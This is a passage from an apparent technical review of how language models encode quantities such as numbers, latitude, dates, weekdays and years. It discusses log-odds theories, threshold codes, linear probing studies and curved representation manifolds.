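The average of two such log-odds, 500 against 400 and 500 against 600, is even more local. It is 2 at m = 500, falls steadily on both sides, and is zero for every m below 400 or above 600. A weighted sum of the representation's coordinates thus behaves just like a limited-range feature. Researchers have found such features in language models, but here the behavior follows from the predictions alone. For bell-shaped predictions with a spread of 100, the same average is 0.5 for every m, so it carries no information about m.

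If the tails are heavier still, the log-odds can move back toward zero as the distribution's peak moves farther from both values. As Sarfati and colleagues point out, an ideal observer who has to infer both the mean and the spread from a sample would predict a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. Far from its peak, the distribution is so flat that 400 and 600 become almost equally likely again. The table gives the log-odds of 600 against 400 for each shape. The row for Student's t uses a scale of 100 and three degrees of freedom, which makes its tails very heavy.

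| Shape of the predictions | m = 300 | m = 400 | m = 500 | m = 600 | m = 700 | m = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, s = 100 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Bell, s = 200 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Double-exponential, b = 50 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Student's t | −2.2 | −1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Double-exponential predictions also need far more dimensions. The log-odds of k + 1 against k have one value for every m up to k and another for every m from k + 1 upwards. Each step in m therefore changes exactly one of these neighbouring log-odds, a different one each time, so every step needs a new independent direction. A scale from 0 to 999 would need 999 directions, nearly half of the 2,048 dimensions of the Llama-3.2 model in the experiment. A model that used fewer could only approximate the double-exponential shape.

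The midpoint test distinguishes the two shapes. With double-exponential predictions, averaging the vectors for m = 300 and m = 700 makes every number from 300 to 700 equally likely, because each number's distances to 300 and 700 add up to 400. With b = 50, the standard deviation more than doubles, from about 71 to 154. At the final layer, double-exponential predictions therefore imply a wider spread at the midpoint, but the layers in between could also cause one.

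It is hard to predict which shape a real model should have. When m is 300 and the spread is 100, the number 600 is only about 1% as likely as 300. A model could get that small probability wrong by a factor of two with little effect on its training loss, but the error would change the log-odds by 0.7. The geometry of the representation far from the peak therefore depends on probabilities that training constrains only weakly. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) also does not assume a bell shape for a model's numerical predictions, since these can have several peaks.

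### Threshold codes

With double-exponential predictions, the log-odds of k + 1 against k takes just two values, and which one it takes depends on whether m is greater than k. That is a two-valued concept. The other natural way to extend the theories is to start from such concepts directly, with a threshold code. If each threshold ("greater than 0", "greater than 1" and so on) has its own perpendicular direction, as the two-valued theories suggest for separate concepts, the levels from 0 to 3 become

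0 = (0, 0, 0), 1 = (1, 0, 0), 2 = (1, 1, 0), 3 = (1, 1, 1).

Adding up the coordinates recovers the level exactly, so a linear probe would score a perfect R². But the path turns through a right angle at every step, and its two ends are √3 (about 1.7) apart instead of 3. On a longer scale, levels that differ by 100 are only ten times as far apart as neighbours. The point halfway between level 0 and level 3, (½, ½, ½), is equally far from all four levels.

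A threshold code is still much more orderly than a simplex, where all levels are equally far apart. We can tell these arrangements apart by leaving one level out when fitting the probe. The table assumes a probe with an intercept and the smallest weights that fit the other three levels. Distances are in steps between neighbouring levels.

| Arrangement of levels 0 to 3 | Distance from 0 to 3 | Probe's estimate for level 2, if withheld | Probe's estimate for level 3, if withheld |
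|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Threshold code | 1.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Corners of a simplex | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

With a threshold code, a probe can predict values withheld from the middle of the scale but not values beyond the end of its training range, because the last coordinate never changes in the training data. A test that withholds values at random would mostly withhold them from the middle, so it could not distinguish a threshold code from a straight line.

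Plots can mislead in a similar way. With many equally common levels, the first principal component of a threshold code accounts for about 61% of the variation and the second for about 15%. The levels form a smooth parabola when plotted along these two components. The plot doesn't show that, in the full space, each step from one level to the next is at a right angle to the one before.

Threshold codes are hard to derive from the two-valued theories because thresholds cannot vary freely. A number greater than 5 is also greater than 3, for example. Ten thresholds have 1,024 combinations of values, but only 11 can occur. On a scale of 1,000 equally common levels, two neighbouring thresholds near the middle have a correlation of 0.998, which makes them almost the same concept. Each threshold also has only one counterfactual pair on the scale, since "greater than 3" changes only between 3 and 4.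 The claim that all the pairs for a concept point the same way is therefore trivial unless the pairs include different forms of the numbers, such as "three" and "four" along with "third" and "fourth".

Jiang and colleagues assume that every combination of concept values is possible when they prove that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. When they left out randomly chosen combinations in simulations, the directions for tokens stayed fairly consistent, but those for texts did not. With 10 concepts, differences for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.95 for token unembeddings and 0.78 for texts. With 12 concepts, the averages were 0.90 and 0.55. A threshold code rules out combinations far more systematically than these simulations did.

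Nested categories such as animal and mammal are the closest case to an ordered scale that researchers have studied. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues that the right angles in Park and colleagues' theory are only approximate in practice and result from how often words appear near one another. If that also applies to numbers, there is little reason to expect exact right angles on a number scale, since neighbouring numbers tend to appear in similar texts.

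Small departures from right angles between steps can make a scale look much straighter. Suppose that every two steps have a cosine similarity of 0.1 instead of 0, an angle of about 84 degrees. Over 100 steps, the parts that the steps share add up in one direction, while the rest point in mostly different directions. The ends are then 33 step lengths apart, compared with 10 for exact right angles, and the path looks nearly straight from a distance although each turn is still sharp. A researcher comparing individual steps might dismiss such a small similarity as noise.

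### Numbers that take several tokens

All of these derivations assume that each number is a single token. But Llama-2 writes one digit per token, so its next-token probabilities concern the first digit, which doesn't rise steadily with size: 95 starts with 9, 105 with 1 and 950 with 9 again. If the model's prediction for the whole number is a bell curve centred on m with a spread of 3, the log-odds of "9" against "1" is about +2.6 at m = 95 and −3.4 at m = 105. At m = 950 it is strongly positive again, because "1" is practically impossible. A straight-line encoding of size could not produce this pattern by itself, because a log-odds that depends only on position along a line can change sign only once.

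The model also does not need to represent the number's size to predict its first digit. If one text makes it certain that the next number is 95, and another makes it certain that the next number is 950, the next token is "9" in both cases. The two texts could have the same final-layer vector, and the model could determine how many digits the number has later.

Llama-2 nonetheless seems to have more information about the next number than it needs to write the first digit. Piskorz and colleagues gave series of numbers to the 7-billion-parameter version and trained probes on its representations just before it wrote the next number. The probes identified that number's order of magnitude with more than 90% accuracy. For series between −1 and 1, they estimated the mean of the model's predictions with an average squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for taking the average of the series. They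 could also estimate how widely the predictions varied.

This shows that information about a number's size is present before the model writes most of its digits. It does not show that the encoding is a straight line, or even that the size can be decoded linearly, because the probes were small neural networks that could combine the last eight layers nonlinearly. Recovering the order of magnitude is also less impressive than it sounds, because the next number in a series is usually about as large as the previous ones, and a probe could have inferred its size from what the model stored about those.

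Log-odds theories have a more basic difficulty with quantities that the model is not about to write. Latitude, for example, has no log-odds of its own after "Paris". The method Park and colleagues used for categories has a related problem with names. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it cannot cover Babe Ruth as an example of a baseball player, because the name is not a single token.

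Defenders of the log-odds theories have a good reply, which is that many other contrasts could jointly carry the quantity. Latitude affects how likely a text is to mention snow, palm trees, reindeer or monsoons. Imagine that the use of "snow" follows a bell curve over latitude with its centre at 50 degrees, and that the use of "palm" follows one centred at 20 degrees, both with a spread of 20. If a text fixes the latitude as c and nothing else affects the choice between the two words, then

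log [P(snow | c) / P(palm | c)] = 0.075·(c − 35) + constant,

where the constant reflects how common the words are overall. This is the earlier formula with the roles exchanged, since the bell curves now belong to the words and not to the text. Each degree further north adds the same amount to the log-odds, even though neither word is a number. A probe could combine thousands of such contrasts into an estimate of latitude.

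The theorem by Liu and colleagues loosely supports a similar argument for texts that leave the latitude uncertain. If the probabilities of the possible latitudes are bell-shaped with mean m and spread s, their formula reduces to the same two coordinates as before, m/s² and −1/(2s²). The log-odds of two words then depend on m/s² multiplied by the difference between the average latitudes associated with each word. The support is only loose because the theorem requires the text and the next token together to nearly determine every concept, which conflicts with a wide spread.

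One experiment by Jiang and colleagues fits the idea of shared contrasts. They compared pairs of sentences that differed in only one word, such as a table being too "wide" or too "narrow" for a doorway. The difference between the two representations had a cosine similarity of 0.31 with the small–big direction in the unembedding vectors, and the similarity was 0.30 for "short" and "tall". So width and height seem to share part of a direction with size. But these were among the three best matches in the set, and each compares only the two ends of a scale.

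The reply depends on its assumption about how people use words. If the bell curves have different spreads, the log-odds include a term in c². The log-odds of a word such as "Seine", which belongs to a single region, may change only there, much like the limited ranges that double-exponential predictions produce. Other words may come into use only past a certain latitude and together form a threshold code. In all these cases, latitude would be linearly decodable if some weighted sum of the contrasts approximated it, but only particular patterns of word use would give a straight-line encoding.

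Training may also enforce this only weakly. The word right after "Paris" is seldom "snow" or "palm", so errors in their relative odds add little to the loss there. Latitude is more useful for predicting later words, but attention carries it to those positions from earlier layers, where the softmax algebra does not apply.

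## Reading places and dates by linear regression

Gurnee and Tegmark recovered latitudes from tens of thousands of place names, whereas earlier studies had used a few hundred well-known cities. Lee and colleagues count the result as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The result is good evidence that latitude can be decoded linearly, but much weaker evidence that it is encoded along a straight line.

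### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places with their coordinates and three lists of people, works and headlines with their dates. The people died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, the songs, films and books came out between 1950 and 2020, and the headlines appeared in the New York Times between 2010 and 2020. The researchers ran each name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and through six smaller Pythia models. At every layer they saved the representation at the name's last token and fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They also fitted a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden neurons. The table gives R² at 60% of the model's depth, on names the probes had not seen.

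| List | Names | Linear, 7B | Nonlinear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
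| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, probably because it was trained on about seven times as much text. Putting ten random tokens in front of a name lowered the scores. New York was the hardest list, since most of its bridges, schools and housing blocks are obscure.

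Some individual neurons also tracked location or date. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates and applies a simple function to it. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. The output of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Nobody had trained this neuron to predict dates, so the model itself computes something similar to the probe's weighted sum, though only interventions can show how the model uses the result.

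### What a name gives away

A probe can score highly on latitude even if the model does not represent latitude. If the model has a separate, perpendicular direction for each country, the probe can add up these directions, each multiplied by its country's average latitude, and so predict that average for every town in the country. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility themselves, and Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well such a lookup would do. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than any Llama-2 model achieved. Guessing the average year of death for each person's century gives an R² of 1.00 to two decimals.

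*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (Slatton, Chou and Chung, 2026) presents a theory that helps to explain why a lookup is so easy. In this theory, a linear readout must bring every point in a group within a tolerance ε of the group's target value. A group might be a brain's responses to many objects of the same size. The regression capacity is the largest number of groups per dimension for which such a readout exists. With zero tolerance and one point per group, the capacity is 1, because a linear readout in N dimensions can give N independent points any values. The capacity grows with the tolerance and shrinks as the groups become wider or vary in more directions. Slatton and colleagues found that, in recordings from the macaque visual system, the capacity for an object's size and position was higher at later stages of processing.

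The same reasoning applies to countries in a language model. If the places within each country vary in 19 directions, a linear readout that gives them all the same value has to satisfy 20 equations. For 200 countries that makes 4,000 equations, and the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 dimensions. The readout could therefore fit any 200 values, whether they are latitudes or random numbers.

Barenholtz also used static word embeddings to test how much of the score comes from word associations alone. These embeddings give each word a single vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it, and no network processes the name as a whole. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which remove any doubt about which person or place a name refers to, reached 0.79 and 0.80.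 On the same names, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored about 0.9 for coordinates and 0.82 for year of death.

Some of these associations are easy to recognise. Names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". This supports the earlier suggestion that many small contrasts between words can together encode a place's latitude.

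To allow for such cues, *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, the best score that simple properties of the input allow, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. Garg revisited four well-known probing studies, one of them on geography, and computed a floor from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up against this floor, but the text largely explained others. The gap between floor and ceiling also matters when comparing datasets. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, but the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe still recovered about four-fifths of what was available.

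### Decodable, straight and evenly spaced

Even a perfect linear probe for a quantity z would not determine the shape of the curve that the representation follows as z varies. In a straight-line encoding, z is linearly decodable, the curve lies on a straight line, and equal steps in z are equal steps in space. The curve (z, z²) has only the first of these properties. A probe with weights 1 and 0 reads z from it perfectly, but the representation moves by (1, −1) as z goes from −1 to 0 and by (1, 1) as z goes from 0 to 1, and these two steps are at right angles. The step size also changes, since raising z from 0 to 0.1 moves the representation by 0.10, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 moves it by 0.21. Curves in many dimensions can also bend a great deal and still allow a perfect linear readout.

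A curve can also be straight but have unevenly spaced points. If the representation is z³ times a fixed vector, the points lie on one line in the right order. For values of z spread evenly between −1 and 1, however, a linear probe for z reaches an R² of only 0.84, while a nonlinear probe could reach 1 by taking the cube root.

Gurnee and Tegmark's main argument for linearity was that their nonlinear probes never improved on the linear ones by more than 0.02. They took this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". The comparison supports only the more cautious claim. A nonlinear probe improves on a linear one only if it finds information about z that no weighted sum provides. On the curve (z, z²) the linear probe already scores 1, so a nonlinear probe cannot do better, however sharply the curve bends. The comparison does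 count against a cubic spacing, where the nonlinear probe would have gained 0.16.

The comparison also has limited power to detect small effects. In half of the 18 comparisons, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one, by almost 0.1 for headlines in the smallest Llama-2. Since a network with 256 hidden neurons can compute any weighted sum, the nonlinear probe must have been poorly fitted in these cases, and poor fitting can also hide a small gain.

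Gurnee and Tegmark also fitted probes to only the first few principal components of the representations. As they added components, the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the predictions, rose much faster than R². They concluded that the model has its own coordinates for space and time, which the probe has to convert into degrees or years. This would fit a curve that orders dates correctly but spaces them unevenly. But part of the gap between the two measures arises because R² is roughly the square of a correlation, so predictions with a correlation of 0.7 have an R² of about 0.5 even if the encoding is a straight line with noise.

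### Testing for a straight line

The most direct test reverses the regression by predicting the representation from z and checking whether the average errors still depend on z. If the encoding is a straight line, they don't. Equivalently, every weighted sum of the representation's coordinates is, on average, a linear function of z, so no linear probe can read any function of z that is uncorrelated with z.

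Modell searched for such functions in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, using about 29,500 of the songs, films and books. The method learns a function of the date and the weights that best predict it, then looks for another function uncorrelated with those already found. After a rotation that made each function concentrate on as few years as possible, the first five roughly corresponded to decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on new examples. At most one combination of five uncorrelated functions can be linear in the date, so the average representation follows a curved path as the date changes. For places in the United States, the best-predicted function scored higher than latitude or longitude, and many others singled out individual states.

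This is good evidence against a straight line, but it depends on Modell's assumption that everything else the representation contains is independent of the date. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that songs, films and books are unevenly distributed over time, and that the first few principal components separated the types of name. If films were unusually common in one decade, the average representation would bend towards films in that decade, even if the date itself were encoded along a straight line. Repeating the test on songs alone would help rule this out.

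Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the probes extrapolate, by removing one country, New York borough, century or decade at a time from the training data and then testing the probe on it. They measured the proximity error, which for a given name is the share of names whose predictions land closer to its true value than its own prediction does. The error is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for random ones. For the largest model, removing a century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119. Removing a country raised the error for places from 0.071 to 0.164, and removing a borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. The probes tended to place a removed country in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance.

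A threshold code would also pass the test on centuries, because most centuries have training data on both sides. Barenholtz removed larger blocks, either a consecutive fifth of the historical figures, ordered by year of death, or a whole continent. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to 0.19. For coordinates it fell below zero, which means guessing the mean of the missing places would have worked better.

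These failures are evidence that the probe had not found a straight scale, but they don't prove that none exists. The penalty in ridge regression pulls predictions towards the training mean, which distorts them most beyond the training range. A probe may also rely on the vocabulary of particular periods because this works well on the training data, even if the representation contains a straighter direction.

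*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple test of whether one direction serves the whole range. It uses newer commercial models from OpenAI, Google and other companies, which turn a whole text into one vector. The researchers subtracted the vectors of some texts from those of others at the opposite end of a period, then ranked all the texts by their similarity to this difference. The method recovered much of the chronological order of presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019. This is evidence against a simplex, where all the texts between the two ends would tie. It doesn't rule out a threshold code, whose levels are also in the right order along the line between its ends, and it doesn't test whether equal intervals of time produce equal steps.

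One direction should also work for every type of name. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without one type, such as books, and then tested them on that type. For the largest model, the proximity error did not change for historical figures, rose from 0.113 to 0.147 for places worldwide, and rose from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books. The rank correlation for songs, films and books stayed high, so the direction still seemed to work, but the probe shifted the dates of the left-out type as a group, either too early or too late.

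A direction that works across the world should also separate north from south within a country. Barenholtz found that it barely did. Within centuries, the correlation between true and predicted years of death was only 0.12, and within countries it was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But it is important to compare these figures with what a straight-line encoding would give. If a fraction s of the variation lies within groups and the probe's errors are equally large everywhere, the expected correlation within groups is

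r = √[R²s / (R²s + 1 − R²)].

For years of death, s is 0.004 and R² is 0.78, so the formula gives 0.12. The weak ordering within centuries is what a straight but noisy encoding would produce. For places, the formula gives 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude, well above the measured values. The places therefore look more like a collection of countries than like points on an even scale.

Barenholtz then removed everything that a linear function of country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to what was left. This probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. The best direction for comparing two towns in France seems to differ from the best direction for comparing France with Norway. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that the model stores a place as a mixture of nearby reference points on several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods.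 A probe could read latitude from such a mixture even if no single direction represented latitude at every scale.

### Changing the coordinates

How bent a curve looks also depends on the coordinates. At the final layer, rescaling or any other invertible linear map leaves every prediction the same, provided that the unembedding vectors change to match. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove a converse in *All or None*. If two models assign the same next-token probabilities after every text, an invertible linear map connects their final-layer representations, apart from components that don't affect the probabilities. This holds even if the models have different numbers of dimensions.

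Some linear properties therefore belong to all models with the same probabilities or to none. Marconato and colleagues show this for probes that use a model's representation of a text to predict how the model would answer a question placed after it, such as "Is the text written in English?". If a linear probe can do this for one model, one can do it for all the others, provided that it uses only the parts of the representation that affect the probabilities. The definition assumes that each answer is a single token, so it covers a choice between "north" and "south" but not an exact latitude.

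An invertible linear map takes straight lines to straight lines and keeps evenly spaced points on a line evenly spaced. A straight-line encoding therefore stays straight under any such change of coordinates, but many of the measurements researchers use to judge straightness can change.

| Property of the representation curve | Survives every invertible linear change? |
|---|---|
| A weighted sum recovers the quantity exactly | Yes, with new weights |
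| The curve lies on a straight line | Yes |
| Equal steps in the quantity are equal steps along that line | Yes |
| The number of dimensions the curve spans | Yes |
| The share of the variation that lies off the fitted line | No, unless it is zero |
| The angle between two steps of a bent curve | No |
| The relative lengths of steps in different directions | No |
| Which principal component comes first | No |

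On the curve (z, z²), with z spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 21% of the variation lies off the straight line. Multiplying the second coordinate by 0.1 lowers the share to 0.3%, and multiplying it by 3 raises the share to 71%, yet a perfect linear probe exists in all three cases. A finding that 95% of the variation lies along one line is therefore hard to interpret, because the figure depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Modell's test and extrapolation instead check whether the curve bends at all.

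Even a measured R² can change with the choice of coordinates, because, as Yao and colleagues point out, the penalty in ridge regression depends on them. Shrinking a coordinate means the probe needs a larger weight, which the penalty discourages. Comparing a probe with a neuron can involve a similar problem. Gurnee and Tegmark looked at both a neuron's input weights, which read from the representation, and its output weights, which write to it. A probe also reads from the representation, so its angle to the output weights depends on the choice of coordinates.

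Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's geometry in its particular coordinates is a fact about that model, but argue that a researcher should then check whether the geometry recurs in other training runs. There is some evidence that training favours orderly geometry. Marconato and colleagues note that the components with no effect on the probabilities could distort a plot of principal components without limit. In practice, such plots often show neat parallel lines, so these distortions are probably small.

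### Longitude and the night sky

Longitude cannot have a straight-line encoding around the whole globe. Fiji lies at about 178 degrees east and Samoa at about 172 degrees west, so they are only 10 degrees apart, but their longitudes differ by 350 when written as 178 and −172. If neighbouring places have similar representations, a weighted sum gives them similar values, and at least one of those values must be badly wrong.

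This problem is hard to detect from an R² score. Suppose a model represents places along the equator as points on a circle. If the places are spread evenly around the whole circle, the best linear probe for longitude reaches an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. But the Pacific contains few places, and if the places are instead spread evenly from 120 degrees west to 150 degrees east, the same circle gives an R² of 0.90. The largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91 for latitude and longitude together, and we cannot tell from a score of this size whether the model represents places on a flat map or a globe.

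The night sky is a better test because stars lie in every direction. Astronomers give their positions by declination, which corresponds to latitude, and right ascension, which corresponds to longitude and jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, studied 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 other objects in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They put each object's name into 25 prompts about its neighbours, such as "in star atlases X lies close to". They took the first eight principal components of the representations and used linear regression to predict each object's three coordinates on a sphere, leaving that object out of the fit. In six of the models, R² was 0.65 to 0.85 at the best layers, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a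 radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

To test whether the models represent the sky as a sphere or a flat chart, Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted the squared distances between representations as a weighted sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. They could not separate declination from the matching coordinate of the sphere, because the two are almost identical. But right ascension received a weight of zero or less, while the other two coordinates of the sphere received clearly positive weights. The models therefore seem to represent the sky as a sphere within these eight components.

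The experiment only tests interpolation between close neighbours, because when the researchers leave out the star Betelgeuse, its neighbour Rigel and their constellation Orion remain in the data. The sphere also depends heavily on the prompt. With prompts on other topics, such as an object's age or discovery, it almost disappeared from the first eight components. The models also seem to store their exact knowledge of coordinates elsewhere. When asked directly for coordinates, the models that reason before answering located most of the stars and other objects to within one degree. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the only one of the seven models whose representations showed little sign of a sphere, did so for over 70% of them.

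The prompts also make the night sky a better case for log-odds theories than the latitude of Paris, because the next token is likely to name a neighbour. Suppose a text is about an object in the direction u, a vector of length 1, and the probability that the next token names an object in the direction uₖ is proportional to exp(κ uₖ·u). This is the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, and κ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Then

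log [P(k | u) / P(j | u)] = κ(uₖ − uⱼ)·u.

The log-odds of any two neighbours is a weighted sum of the three coordinates of u. The part of the final-layer representation that affects these odds would therefore lie on a sphere or a stretched sphere, and right ascension would not be one of its coordinates. However, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found the sphere in earlier layers, such as layer 66 of 88 in Mistral Large 2. They leave open whether its directions are related to the unembedding vectors.

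## Curves for months, years and maps, and where they come from

Weekdays and months repeat in a cycle, so a straight line cannot represent them. A model's average representations of years also lie along a curve, even though years do not repeat. The most developed explanation of these shapes starts from how often words appear near one another. Like the theories about "king" and "queen", it uses logarithms of probability ratios, but its hidden variables are continuous.

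### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked when several directions should count as a single feature. Suppose a feature assigns each text a point in a plane. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of the plane splits it into two simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active together, and irreducible otherwise. They suggest latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, as an example of parts that are never active together. A feature whose points lie on a circle is irreducible because, however the axes are turned, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values.

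Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this definition concerns how the points are distributed, not what the model does with them. It also doesn't require two separate quantities, since the curve (z, z²) is irreducible even though z is a single number.

To find such features, they grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by similarity and rebuilt the model's representations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring. Out of 1,000 groups, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th on a combined score for irreducibility. The rings were usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

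Engels and colleagues then asked models 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 of them correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can evidently have a circle without being able to do arithmetic on it.

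To test whether the better models use their circles, the researchers fitted a linear probe from the first five principal components to a circle with the days at equal angles. They then moved a representation to another day's place on that circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in the whole representation from a prompt about the other day. Since the rest was averaged, the information about the day must have come from the plane. Further tests on Mistral, which moved representations to points all over the plane, suggested that the angle encodes the day.

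It is less clear whether the points between the days mean anything. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which Engels and colleagues took as evidence of a continuous circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the model is least sensitive to small changes at seven places on the ring, one for each weekday, so a steady movement around the ring changes the output in steps. Times of day, uncertainty about the day and ordinary text did not fill the gaps between these places. The slight shift towards Sunday is compatible with this, because the shifted point can still be well within the region the model treats as Monday. So although the weekday circle is good evidence that models use a two-dimensional arrangement, it does little to show that they use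 it for a continuous quantity.

### A bending curve for years

The years of the twentieth century are a better test because there are a hundred of them. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, took GPT-2's representations of these years from the same sparse autoencoder features and scaled each vector to length 1. They linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and measured each year's position as the length of the shortest path from 1900 along these links. The rank correlation between position and date was 0.97 by Kendall's measure and over 0.99 by Spearman's, so the years are almost perfectly in order along the curve, which visibly bends through three dimensions.

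Modell and colleagues describe such curves with two hypotheses. One is that values and directions correspond continuously, so that each value has exactly one direction and a small change in the value makes only a small change in the direction. The curve then has no breaks and never crosses itself. The other hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows. For small d this means

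cosine similarity ≈ 1 − c·d²,

with the same c everywhere on the scale. Two vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the step between these values has length √(2c)·d. Their Theorem 1 adds up many small steps to show that length along the curve is proportional to length on the original scale. If calendar time satisfied both hypotheses, the stretch of curve from 1900 to 1940 would be as long as the stretch from 1940 to 1980.

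The theorem holds whether the curve is a gentle arc or a tight coil, so it does not imply a straight-line encoding. A researcher would have to measure the quantity along the curve, because the straight-line distance between two points can be much shorter than the distance along the curve.

GPT-2's years failed this test with ordinary calendar distances, because recent years were further apart along the curve. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between the two kinds of distance rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The scale is plausible for a model trained on more text about recent events, but they chose it after the calendar scale had failed and tested it on only one model. For the days of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding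 model, ordinary circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97 without any such adjustment.

They also suggest why a curve might be useful. On a straight line, a weighted sum of coordinates can only rise or fall steadily with the year. If the representation also has coordinates for the square and cube of the year, a weighted sum can compute any cubic function of the year, including one that peaks in the 1950s. The next layer starts by computing weighted sums, so bending lets it compute more functions of the same quantity. This benefit doesn't explain how training produces these particular bends.

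### From word counts to distances

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the curves to word counts. Their proofs concern static word embeddings such as word2vec. Write Pᵢ for the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ for the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that training makes the inner product of two word vectors approximate

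Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ≈ log [Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)].

For two words that appear together twice as often as chance would suggest, M is 0.67 and the logarithm is 0.69. The approximation is worse for strong associations because M can never exceed 2. At ten times the chance rate, M is 1.64 and the logarithm is 2.30.

This is close to the algebra of log-odds. Take the vector w of any third word a, such as "throne", and compare its inner products with "queen" and "king":

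w(a)·(w(queen) − w(king)) ≈ log [P(queen | a) / P(king | a)] − log [P(queen) / P(king)],

where P(queen | a) is the probability of "queen" near a. The right side measures how much the presence of a changes the odds of "queen" against "king". The softmax expression has the same form, with a whole text in place of the word a.

The new assumption is about text. Karkada and colleagues suppose that, for words such as months or years, M depends only on the interval d between them. They call this translation symmetry. January and February would then appear together as often, relative to chance, as June and July. If C(d) is the value of M at interval d, the squared distance between two word vectors is

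|wᵢ − wⱼ|² = 2·(C(0) − C(d)).

Equal intervals therefore give equal distances anywhere on the scale, but the path can still curve. The table illustrates this with three equally spaced sizes, giving the distances between their vectors for four ways the log-ratio could fall. These distances depend only on differences in C, so adding a constant to all three values wouldn't change them.

| How C falls with distance | C(0), C(1), C(2) | Small to medium | Small to large | Angle at medium |
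|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the square of the distance | 0, −0.5, −2 | 1 | 2 | 180° |
| By equal amounts | 0, −0.5, −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 90° |
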